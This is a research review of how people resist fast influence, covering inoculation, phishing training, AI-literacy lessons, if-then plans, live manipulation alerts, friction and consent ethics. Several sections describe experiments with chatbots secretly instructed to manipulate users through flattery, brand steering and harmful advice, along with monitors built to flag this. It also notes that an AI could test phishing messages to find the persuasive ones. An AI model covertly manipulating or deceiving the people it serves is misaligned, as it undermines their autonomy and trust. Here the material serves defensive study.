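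Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, analyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and reached the opposite conclusion. Games and videos consistently helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford points out that inoculation's proponents ran the experiments. That is a reason for others to repeat them, but the meta-analysis is still the better evidence on whether inoculation can help people tell reliable from unreliable news, because it draws on more data.

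The result also depends on what people have to tell apart. If the unreliable posts in a study use emotional language and the reliable ones don't, people can do well just by spotting the language. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, tested spotting manipulation and judging truth separately in five studies with 7,286 people. They based headlines on real true and false stories and varied whether each was emotionally manipulative. A video about emotional manipulation helped people identify it but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. People got better at judging truth when the researchers also drew their attention to accuracy, because they then believed more of the true headlines.

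Someone who recognizes a tactic still has to decide what to believe, because true stories can use manipulative language and false ones can be dry. Inoculation might also protect people by changing what they read. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, found that inoculation discouraged people from using dubious sources but failed to neutralize the misinformation itself. The flattery banners might help in the same way, by discouraging people from using the chatbot.

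Most of these experiments asked people to evaluate posts or headlines, which people tend not to do while scrolling, so the results probably overstate how often trained people would notice a tactic in everyday use.

### How quickly the protection fades

Maertens and colleagues tracked the effects of inoculation for about a month in five experiments with 11,759 people. Some participants received a booster after eight or nine days. The table shows the benefit over no inoculation as d.

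| Training | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate misinformation | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The game had the largest initial effect, but it was no longer clearly detectable nine days later. That experiment was the smallest, with 674 people, so a modest effect may have remained undetected. The text lost about half of its effect in the first eight days and much less over the next three weeks, as you would expect if people were forgetting it.

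The experiments in the three rows measured different things. The game and video experiments asked people to rate social media posts, which mainly tests recognition. The text experiment came closer to measuring resistance. Participants estimated how many climate scientists agree that humans cause global warming, then read a misleading petition that disputed this agreement. On its own, the petition lowered the average estimate by 4.8 percentage points. Among people who had read the inoculation text just beforehand, the estimate rose by 7.3 points, presumably because the text had also told them about the agreement. Some of the benefit may have come from learning about the agreement rather than how to resist misleading claims.

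Across the experiments, people's memory of the training predicted its effect better than their motivation did. In the last video experiment, a booster that repeated how to spot emotional language produced the 0.44 in the table, while one that only reminded people of the threat from misinformation left the effect at 0.26, about the same as no booster. This counts against training that tries to alarm people and suggests that a brief reminder every week or two of how to spot manipulation would be an easy improvement. Maertens and colleagues caution that the protection is weaker than a medical vaccine's and wears off faster.

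### Clicking on phishing emails

A phishing email imitates a trustworthy sender to get people to click a link or enter a password. Employees often handle email by routine while thinking about other work, so they can easily click before they think. Many companies send their own staff fake phishing emails as a drill, and those who click usually land on a page that explains their mistake. These drills test resistance better than headline ratings do, because they record what people do at work over many months. But they don't record how long people thought before clicking, and some will have clicked after thinking it over.

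Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested the usual phishing drill on 14,733 employees of a large company, who each received eight fake emails over 15 months. A random half saw a training page whenever they fell for one. This half clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), compared with about 5.2% (3,087 clicks) for the other half. The page may have reassured people. In a small survey after the experiment, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe.

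Short warnings at the top of suspicious emails reduced clicks by nearly two thirds in the same experiment. The company put these warnings only on its own fake emails, though, so employees may have learned that a warning meant a drill.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, found a small benefit from training. They analyzed eight months of phishing drills with 19,789 employees of a large health care organization in San Diego. Employees who clicked the link in a drill email saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message. On average, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. The table shows the share of employees who clicked in four of the ten emails.

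| Topic of the email | Untrained | Four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Training affected click rates much less than the choice of email did. An attacker who switched from the login message to the one about vacation policy would gain far more clicks than the training prevented. An AI system that wrote and tested many messages could presumably find the persuasive ones quickly.

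The 1.7 points may understate what the training did for those who received it. Only people who clicked saw a training page, and 44% of employees never clicked during the study. But those who saw one seldom read it. More than half of visits lasted less than ten seconds, and people confirmed finishing the material in only 24% of visits.

Employees who had finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had received one without finishing it. Each additional static page that people finished was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that interactive training teaches more than static pages. However, people had to answer every question to finish the interactive exercise but only had to scroll to a button to finish a static page, so those who finished the exercise may have been more careful to begin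 with. People who had just taken the organization's compulsory yearly course clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier, so the course did not seem to help either.

Other organizations have reported better results. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that the share of employees who fell for fake emails dropped from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August during continuous training, then settled at around 4.2%. A trend like this is hard to interpret unless untrained employees receive the same emails, because click rates vary widely from one email to another. In San Diego, they ranged from under 2% to over 30%.

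The advice on the training page may matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 drills with 19,341 staff and faculty at a university. Those who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. After accounting for those differences, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

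This increase was larger when the next email used similar persuasive cues, although people who had learned to spot those cues should have done better. It largely disappeared after pages that urged people to report suspicious emails, appealed to emotions or offered simple rules of thumb. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email made the increase slightly larger. But each drill had its own email and its own page, so these comparisons depend on only 17 combinations, and the emails may explain some of the differences. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the study can't show how they would have behaved without training.

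### Lessons about AI

Some researchers want to train people to resist influence from AI itself, as *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes. The few experiments so far have mostly tested short lessons on how AI systems work and where they fail.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested such a lesson with 36 Estonian high school students. Nineteen read the lesson, which took about four minutes and included examples of the chatbot's errors, while the other 17 read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT. Students then saw eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each one.

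Students who had read the lesson rejected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 44% in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19%, and that difference was significant. The gap between the two rejection rates was therefore 14 percentage points for students who had read the lesson and 25 for the others. The lesson seems to have made students more distrustful without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With only 36 students, though, the experiment could have missed a considerable benefit.

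These decisions took about a minute and a half on average, so students had time to check the answers. Those who took longer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones, so it's not clear that they judged any better.

Other lessons have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how middle-school students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested brief lessons about asking ChatGPT for health advice on 592 Australian adults without university degrees. On a five-point scale, intentions to ask it riskier questions averaged 2.42 after an animation and 3.12 without a lesson, while intentions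 to ask safer questions did not change. The animation seems to have made people warier of riskier questions rather than of ChatGPT in general, although people don't always act on their intentions.

TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two image-classification experiments in which urging people to be sceptical of an AI's advice did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. Teaching people which uses of AI are risky may therefore work better than only encouraging doubt.

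Training against manipulative design has one striking but unreliable success. In *Mind the Dark* (Khan, Daud and Shahid, 2025), 147 schoolchildren in Lahore saw screens from the game Dragon City, including one where a crying dragon begs the player to buy its freedom. Before a short lecture on such tricks, 54 of the children said they would pay, and afterwards only 6 did. But the children were answering a hypothetical question about a screen they had already seen, just after adults had explained the right answer, and the study had no comparison group without the lecture. In a more realistic test with adults, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) found that a briefing before conversations with a manipulative chatbot did not significantly reduce how often participants followed its advice.

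### Deciding on a response beforehand

The lessons about AI leave people to decide how to respond while they are being influenced, whereas an if-then plan lets them decide beforehand. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, who calls these plans implementation intentions, has people link a cue to a response in one sentence: "If I see X, then I will do Y." The cue should later bring the response to mind with little effort, much as a familiar setting triggers a habit, but without the many repetitions a habit needs.

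An if-then plan that works could be as fast as the influence it defends against, which would answer the worry that awareness always comes too late. In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that people with if-then plans were more successful in reaching their goals (d = 0.65). Most of those goals, such as exercising more, left people plenty of time to act.

Saaid Mendoza, Gollwitzer and David Amodio tested if-then plans on much faster responses in 2010. Their participants played a computer game in which Black and White men appeared holding either a gun or a harmless object. Players had a fraction of a second to press one key to shoot armed men or another to spare unarmed ones. People playing this game tend to mistakenly shoot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed White men. Players who made a plan such as "If I see a person, then I will ignore his race" made fewer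 errors than players who only had the goal of avoiding bias. An analysis of the errors suggested that planning gave people more control over their responses but left the underlying stereotype as strong as before.

This is good evidence that preparation can change responses that happen too fast for deliberation, but weaker evidence that the change lasts, because participants used their plans right after making them. In 2016 Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine methods of reducing people's automatic preference for White over Black people, including an if-then plan. All nine worked immediately in a sample of 6,321 people, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later. People in that study had no particular reason to keep using their plan, so someone who renewed it regularly might keep the benefit, as people did with inoculation boosters.

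Strong habits may also override a plan. In a 2009 study by Thomas Webb, Sheeran and Aleksandra Luszczynska, if-then plans reduced smoking among people with weak or moderate smoking habits but not among those with strong ones. This is discouraging for heavy phone users, who might most want a plan's help.

A plan also needs a cue that the person knows beforehand and will notice in time. Reaching a payment page is such a cue, so a plan against pre-ticked boxes could be "If I reach a payment page, then I will look for ticked boxes." Saying goodbye to a companion app is another, because users know when they have said it and can plan to close the app without reading the reply. The two-square task by Dezfouli and colleagues had no such cue, because the manipulation lay in rewards that participants never saw. A slanted autocomplete suggestion is visible but gives no cue either, because it looks like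 any other suggestion.

A manipulator who learns of a common plan can also avoid the cue that triggers it, for example by moving the extra charge to a page before payment. People can also act on a plan when nothing is wrong, just as the shopper who closed every pop-up by reflex closed useful ones too.

People can get around some of these problems by choosing a cue that they control. A writer could plan, "If I open a new document, then I will write down my opinion before I turn on suggestions." They would not have to detect any bias, and if the tool turned out to be unbiased, they would have lost only a minute. The plan would help only while they kept following it, and researchers could check after a few weeks whether they still did.

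## Alerts and pauses at the moment of choice

An if-then plan works only if the user notices its cue, but software could detect the cue instead. A live alert appears during an interaction when a program detects a manipulative move, so users don't have to remember a lesson or stay on guard. Friction, a deliberate delay or extra step, interrupts a user's automatic action and doesn't depend on detecting manipulation. Two experiments from 2026 found that live alerts helped people resist manipulative chatbots. However, research on computer security warnings suggests that the benefit could fade as people get used to the alerts.

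### Naming the tactic in each reply

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes DISARM, an interface that shows users how a chatbot is manipulating them. In October 2026 its designers reported an experiment in which 488 American adults asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them toward something harmful, such as risky decisions if they asked about managing money. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority.

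About half of the participants used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen said that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in its latest reply. From then on, a small tag marked every reply that contained a manipulative tactic. Participants who clicked on a reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, its possible effect on them and the hidden aim it might serve. The other participants talked to the same chatbot in an ordinary window.

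All participants rated how true a related statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it (d = 0.50). After adjustment for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

The chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, and the DISARM interface read that plan, so it did not have to detect the manipulation. Nobody outside the company that runs a commercial chatbot could do this. The researchers also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labeled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). An AI classifier agreed with either of them barely more than chance (0.01 to 0.11). The experiment therefore shows what alerts might achieve with a nearly perfect detector,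 which does not yet exist for manipulation this subtle.

It is also unclear which part of DISARM helped. The control group saw no notice, so a single sentence warning that the chatbot could be manipulative might have provided much of the benefit. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved a chatbot's influence without any tags, using a card that people saw once, before the conversation. As in that experiment, some participants may also have reported less change than they felt.

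The chatbot was instructed to back off when a user resisted, so anyone who objected after seeing an alert then faced gentler manipulation. This may also have made DISARM look more effective than it would be against a real manipulator, which might try harder.

As with the flattery banners, people's opinion of the chatbot changed more than their plans. Participants who used DISARM trusted the chatbot's intentions much less (d = 0.84), but their intention to act on its advice fell less (d = 0.52), from 4.24 to 3.23 on a seven-point scale. After the researchers told everyone about the chatbot's hidden aim, people who had not used DISARM were still more willing to follow the advice (3.63 compared with 2.81). Learning about manipulation afterwards may therefore undo less of its effect than learning during the conversation, although DISARM users had also seen many more details.

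The researchers classified all 1,927 messages that DISARM users wrote. Users went along with the chatbot in 40.5% of them, argued with what it had said in 28.4%, and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. These counts include messages from before the first notice, and there are no equivalent counts for the control group, so they can't show whether the alerts made people argue more. People who went along more often moved further toward the chatbot's aim (a correlation of 0.28), but they may have been easier to persuade to begin with.

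### Resisting without noticing

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested AI Watchdog, which they presented in August 2026. It is a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat and barks when a separate AI model detects manipulation in the chatbot's text, called a conversational dark pattern. The model looked for five kinds: flattering the user, favoring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in a topic the user had not raised, and encouraging something harmful.

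In the experiment, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and to research a work presentation. At ten fixed points the chatbot used a dark pattern, and participants then made a related choice. For example, it praised one hotel at length and described a cheaper, higher-rated one in a single flat sentence.

The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30. Two groups read a briefing on dark patterns beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. Two other groups received live alerts, which named the suspected dark pattern and asked a question about the conversation. One group could dismiss the alerts, while the other had to type an answer before continuing. All participants could flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern.

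| Group | Followed the chatbot's steering | Flagged manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live alerts | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live alerts with a required answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the alerts that people could dismiss reduced compliance significantly. Half of the people without a defense chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who received these alerts. The overall reduction was 18 percentage points, but this estimate is uncertain because the groups were small. The reported averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 28 points. The other defenses may also have helped somewhat. The briefings lowered compliance by about 12 points, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

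AI Watchdog agreed with the experiment's script on about 80% of replies, but its task was easier than that of the classifier in the DISARM study. It had to detect only five kinds of manipulation, and its instructions closely matched those the chatbot followed when producing them. It still raised false alarms. The error rates imply that people who could dismiss the alerts saw about 13 in 28 replies, including about four on replies that were not supposed to be manipulative.

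Across all groups, 80% of participants flagged none of the ten manipulative replies. People who received the dismissible alerts flagged hardly more than those without a defense, yet they resisted better. Their low flagging rate is partly due to the study's design, because people have little reason to flag a message that has already triggered an alert. But they also didn't report a stronger presence of dark patterns afterwards. Their average rating was 3.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.5 in the group without a defense.

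They may have taken the alerts for false alarms, or they may have dismissed them without reading, and the interruption alone broke their habit of agreeing. The experiment didn't measure attention, so these are guesses. Either way, asking people whether they noticed manipulation can miss a defense that works. It can also make a defense look better than it is. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Tobias Werner and others in which people who correctly identified an assistant's steering still often chose the product it promoted.

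If an alert can change choices without making people more aware of manipulation, it can also mislead them without their noticing. A company could program its monitor to alert users whenever a chatbot recommended a competitor. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recognize this danger and call for independent audits. They also want monitors to run on the user's device, because a monitor has to process every message and could reveal which users are easiest to steer.

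The alerts might also have made people more reluctant to accept any suggestion. Participants made some choices after ordinary replies, but the reported compliance rates cover only choices made after manipulative replies. Comparing compliance after both kinds of reply would show whether the alerts helped people choose well or only made them reject suggestions more often.

### Alerts that people stop seeing

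Neither experiment lasted longer than one session, and people can start paying less attention to a repeated message within minutes, an effect called habituation. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a research review, describes a study in which people spent about 15 seconds on a message at first but only about 2 seconds after three exposures.

People can habituate to warnings without deciding to ignore them. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. An alert meant to interrupt automatic behavior can therefore lose people's attention automatically.

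*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed this process in 15 people over five consecutive days. Each day, the participants viewed repeated security warnings in a brain scanner while researchers tracked their eyes. Both brain responses and eye movements showed declining attention. Attention recovered partly overnight, but not enough to stop the decline over the week.

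To find out whether behavior changes too, the researchers had 102 students use an app store on their own phones for three weeks. Each weekday the students had to install and rank three apps. The store displayed the permissions each app requested, and the researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data. The students had passed a quiz on these four. They saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, and only about a third listed a dangerous permission.

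At first, students rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those who saw a warning with a different color, layout or animation each time rejected 76%.

In a survey after the three weeks, students rated their concern about the four permissions at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for harmless ones, but they had become less likely to act on that concern when the warning appeared. At least part of this decline was probably habituation, because changing the design helped. Some students may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a dangerous app, but that wouldn't explain why the new design made a difference.

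People could be habituated to AI alerts before they ever see one. *When information security depends on font size* notes that people may ignore a new warning if it looks like familiar notifications. Years of cookie banners and update reminders may therefore have already made AI alerts less effective. Changing an alert's appearance should help for a while, but false alarms would still give people a good reason to stop paying attention.

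DISARM's designers tried to limit the number of interruptions. Their prototype had a panel that constantly listed every tactic, but the 12 people who tried it found it overwhelming and rarely used it. The final version interrupts users only once and lets them choose whether to open later tags. This should slow habituation, though it makes the later tags easier to miss.

### Alerts that arrive at a bad moment

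People also ignore alerts because they are busy with something else. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) studied security messages that interrupted another task. They scanned the brains of 24 people and found much less activity in response to a message when people were doing two things at once. The larger the drop, the more likely people were to disregard the message.

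Messages worked better when they appeared immediately after a task. According to The Register (2016), activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, was then about the same as when people attended to the message alone. BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* reports that 87% of people disregarded messages that appeared while they were transferring a confirmation code. People paid more attention after watching a video or while waiting for a page to load.

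An alert about manipulation can't always wait for such a moment, because the user may act before one comes. Conversations have a natural gap between reading a reply and starting to type. Some people who tried the DISARM prototype complained that the notice appeared before they had finished reading the reply it was about, so the designers delayed the notice. A shopping page with a countdown has no such gap, and its designer has a reason not to add one.

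### Pauses that need no detection

Friction avoids the need for detection because it interrupts every action of a certain kind. The phone app one sec does this for apps that people open out of habit. When a user taps an app they have chosen to restrict, such as Instagram, one sec makes them wait briefly, shows a message encouraging reflection and offers the option not to continue.

*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning et al., 2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. The users abandoned 36% of their attempts to open a restricted app, and made 37% fewer attempts by the sixth week than in the first. TIME reports a combined reduction of 57%. The decline in attempts suggests that the pause may have weakened the habit as well as stopping individual attempts.

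These figures probably overstate what the pause would do for most people. Grüning and colleagues compared users with their own first week, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. People who choose such an app also presumably want to cut down. The one sec website describes Grüning as part of the company's team.

In an online experiment with 500 people, the researchers used social media clips to test each part of the pop-up separately. The option to back out reduced viewing the most, and the delay also reduced it, but the message encouraging people to reflect did not. So the pause may help mainly by giving people an easy way to do what they already wanted. Switching hands may have helped the habitual popcorn eaters for the same reason.

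A randomized trial provides a better comparison. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* tested Wellspent, an app that shows a full-screen reminder when someone exceeds a time limit they set for a social media app. Seventy iPhone users took part for three weeks, and half of them got the reminders. The reminders reduced social media use by about 29 minutes a day, similar to the 22 minutes Allcott and colleagues found with daily limits. However, they did not significantly improve people's confidence in their self-control, according to *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*.

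The evidence for friction is still limited. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, a recent review of ways to reduce excessive use of devices, found friction in only 5 of 32 studies. Friction also delays someone opening Instagram to answer a friend as much as someone opening it without thinking. Manipulators can use it too, since an extra step keeps people from refusing cookies for much the same reason that it keeps them from opening an app.

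Users of these apps need to know in advance which apps they overuse, but they don't have to recognize an influence as it acts on them. This kind of friction therefore lets people apply what they know about themselves ahead of time, when they are calmer. It helps less when people are mistaken about what they want or when the evidence in front of them is distorted.

Warnings can act as friction too. In experiments described in *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior*, fraud warnings slowed people's responses to mobile payment requests. The delay was longest when the risk was moderate, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about requests that were obviously safe or dangerous.

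### Making people think before they accept advice

Researchers who study AI advice use a more demanding kind of friction called cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* gives the examples of delaying the advice and having people make an initial decision without it.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three designs with 199 people, who chose ingredients to make meals healthier with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. One design asked people to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. Together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than designs that simply showed the suggestion with an explanation. But people rated the most protective designs worst, so a company that wants satisfied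 users has little reason to adopt them.

Cognitive forcing helps people more if they enjoy effortful thinking, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a 2026 study of 373 people in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites findings that cognitive forcing can even make people rely more on automated advice.

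Requiring people to answer AI Watchdog's alerts was also a form of cognitive forcing. Those who had to answer complied somewhat more often than those who could dismiss the alerts (63.0% compared with 53.7%), but the difference could be due to chance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing may have used up attention people needed for examining the chatbot's message. Judging from the error rates, people had to write about 13 answers, and any text would do, so some may have typed whatever let them continue.

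It may also matter whether people decide before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. Those who decide first have their own answer to compare it with. AI Watchdog's users had to answer after reading the manipulative reply, which could already have shaped their thinking. Researchers could test this by having some users write down which hotel they prefer, based on price and ratings, before the chatbot describes either one.

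People also need a practical way to check the advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI answers only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem. People can easily look up two hotel ratings, but they can't check flattery about a quarrel in the same way.

### When there is no time for an alert

A live alert can help with a choice only if it detects the manipulation, appears on screen and leaves the person time to read it before responding. A chat allows this because people take several seconds to read a reply and longer to write one, but a choice made in half a second is too fast. When Vance and colleagues showed warnings for three seconds each, people spent more than two of those seconds looking at them. By then, someone glancing at a row of faces or a briefly flashed picture would already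 have formed an impression and perhaps responded.

Many everyday choices fall in between. People take several seconds to answer a cookie banner, so a browser could mark a manipulative one in time if it recognized the design immediately. Autocomplete is harder to flag, because an alert beside each suggestion would compete with it for attention, and writers would soon get used to the alert. Showing suggestions only on request would give writers time to form their own thoughts first.

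Protection against the fastest influences has to come before or after the moment of choice. A warning or an if-then plan can prepare people beforehand. Afterwards, a chance to undo the choice can help if the alert specifies what to reconsider, though the students who revised their anchored estimates corrected only part of the error.

Software could also hold a message until a monitor has checked it for manipulation. DISARM proposes using a chatbot's own planning to stop a manipulative reply before the user sees it. If the monitor is accurate, this would protect people who have no time to think, but they might never learn that anyone had tried to influence them.

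## Whether people can consent to influence they cannot resist

Even the warnings and alerts that worked usually left some of the influence in place. A company might reply that the remaining influence is acceptable if its users know about it and have agreed to it. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) quotes the philosopher Heidi Hurd's remark that it "turns a trespass into a dinner party". But it is less clear whether people can authorize an influence that works on them even when they know about it.

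### What makes consent valid

*The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two meanings of informed consent in medicine. The first is autonomous authorization, in which a patient intentionally permits a professional to do something, substantially understands what they are permitting, and decides without being substantially controlled by others. The second is consent that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form.

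A person can authorize something without satisfying the rules for consent, and vice versa. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a 19-year-old who, after careful thought, agrees to donate a kidney to her twin sister. She has authorized the operation, but her consent has no legal effect because her state sets the age of consent for surgery at 21. Someone who clicks "accept" on a cookie banner without reading it may have satisfied the rules without authorizing anything.

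Disclosure matters only because it helps people understand. A doctor who needs an operation may understand it well without an explanation. A patient who simply follows a doctor's orders submits to the doctor's authority. To consent, the patient has to authorize the treatment, which means using their own authority and accepting some responsibility for what follows.

People also need a real ability to refuse. When they consent to something that continues for months, such as a research study or a subscription, they need to be able to withdraw that consent too, as codes of research ethics have long required.

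Solove argues that everyday consent to data collection rarely comes close to this standard. American companies often post a notice and treat anyone who doesn't opt out as having agreed, though doing nothing doesn't show agreement. Under European law, companies must ask people to opt in, but people receive far too many requests to consider each one. Short notices are too vague to inform people, and even experts cannot fully understand what algorithms will do with the data. These problems mostly concern what people know when they agree. Fast influence adds the problem that it may work just as well on people who know about it.

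### An argument against relying on disclosure

The case against treating disclosure as permission can be set out in four steps:

1. Accepting a service authorizes an influence only if the person can take account of that influence when choosing.
2. People cannot take account of an influence that works even when they know about it.
3. Some fast influence works even when people know about it.
4. So informing people does not by itself authorize that influence.

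The conclusion is modest. It doesn't imply that the influence is wrong, since many influences need nobody's permission.

The third step has the most supporting evidence. Arbitrary numbers, announced defaults and biased autocomplete all influenced people who knew something about them. But other influences weakened considerably after a warning or disclosure, and nobody has tested whether knowing about optimized images helps. Faden and Beauchamp require only a substantial absence of control, so people might validly consent to an influence that disclosure has made weak but not eliminated.

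The second step is more doubtful, because an influence may persist simply because people don't mind it. Someone who reads why a donation amount is preset and leaves it unchanged may have considered the default and approved of it. This objection is a good one for defaults, but it cannot explain anchoring, which persisted even when students could win a prize for accuracy. It also doesn't fit the many social media users who set restrictive time limits for themselves as soon as they could. To find out whether people mind an influence, researchers have to compare what people do when exposed to it with what they choose without it.

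The first step is ambiguous, because "when choosing" could refer to the decision to use the service or to the later choice that the influence affects. Surgical patients cannot resist an anesthetic once it is given, but they can consider its effects when they decide to have the operation, and nobody thinks their later inability to resist makes their consent invalid. The first step is therefore plausible only if it refers to the decision to use the service. The argument fails as it stands, because the experiments mostly show that people cannot resist the influence later. A writer whose opinions shift despite a warning could still have considered that risk beforehand and decided not to use the tool.

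A better version of the argument is about what people understand when they sign up. Patients who consent to an anesthetic know that it will put them to sleep however hard they try to stay awake. To consent in the same way, users of a slanted autocomplete tool would have to know that it may change their views even if they are careful. A notice that suggestions may be biased doesn't include this, and might even lead users to think that being careful is enough. People also tend to believe that such influences mainly affect others.

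Ordinary disclosures are therefore usually not enough for valid consent to influence that persists, but a franker one might be. A company could, for example, tell users that in tests the tool changed the opinions of people who had read the notice about as much as those of people who had not. Some users would still think they were exceptions, so a company relying on their consent would have reason to check whether they had understood.

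### Agreeing in advance

This version allows people to agree now to an influence they will be unable to resist later, which is sometimes what they want. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2015) imagines an alcoholic who asks his wife to help him quit by any technique she can think of, including manipulation. Sunstein compares this to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering toward them. On reflection, the alcoholic wants help against his impulses. Refusing to recognize his consent would deny him help he has good reason to want, and the same reasoning would rule out apps that people install to limit their own phone use.

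Advance consent can be valid, but it matters what the person agreed to. Consent to exposure means agreeing to encounter an influence, as someone does by opening a personalized feed. Consent to a method means agreeing to how the influence works, such as by choosing posts based on what held the person's attention before. Consent to an outcome means agreeing to what it is meant to achieve.

The alcoholic chose the outcome and left the method to his wife. Faden and Beauchamp accept such broad authorizations, even one that lets a doctor make all of a patient's medical decisions. People who sign up for a feed, by contrast, usually agree to exposure and may read something about the method, but leave the outcome to the company, whose interests differ from theirs. Good reasoning may not protect them. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can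 reason well under a nudge while the designer relies on them to guide themselves toward the designer's ends.

Ulysses agreed to hear a song he could not resist, but not to wreck his ship, and the ropes let him listen without steering toward the rocks. A service that appeals to his example should therefore provide a similar restraint, such as a spending cap that users set before they start.

A commitment device like Ulysses's ropes works only if people can't abandon it the moment they want to, which also conflicts with their right to withdraw consent. In Homer's story, the crew tie Ulysses more tightly when he begs them to let him go. A short delay is a reasonable compromise. Allcott and colleagues' participants could change their time limits, but not while they were scrolling. That delay served a goal the users had chosen. A company that makes people wait to cancel a subscription can't defend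 the wait in the same way.

Sunstein notes that people rarely ask anyone to manipulate them, so a manipulator usually has to guess whether they would agree. Manipulation can have a good purpose and still lack consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a woman who has left an abusive partner and is tempted to return. A friend who manipulates her into staying away supports a decision she has already made, and may be right to do so, but she has not consented and it would be better to find another way. An app that claims to know what its users really want has a weaker excuse than the friend, because it could easily ask them.

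### Leaving the service

Another objection is that nobody has to use the service. Most shoppers know that supermarkets put sweets at the checkout to tempt them. If they still choose that supermarket over a nearby rival that doesn't do this, it is hard to see them as victims. Letting people leave also respects their differences, since the same trick may annoy one customer and amuse another. The objection is strong when the influence is obvious, there are alternatives and leaving is easy.

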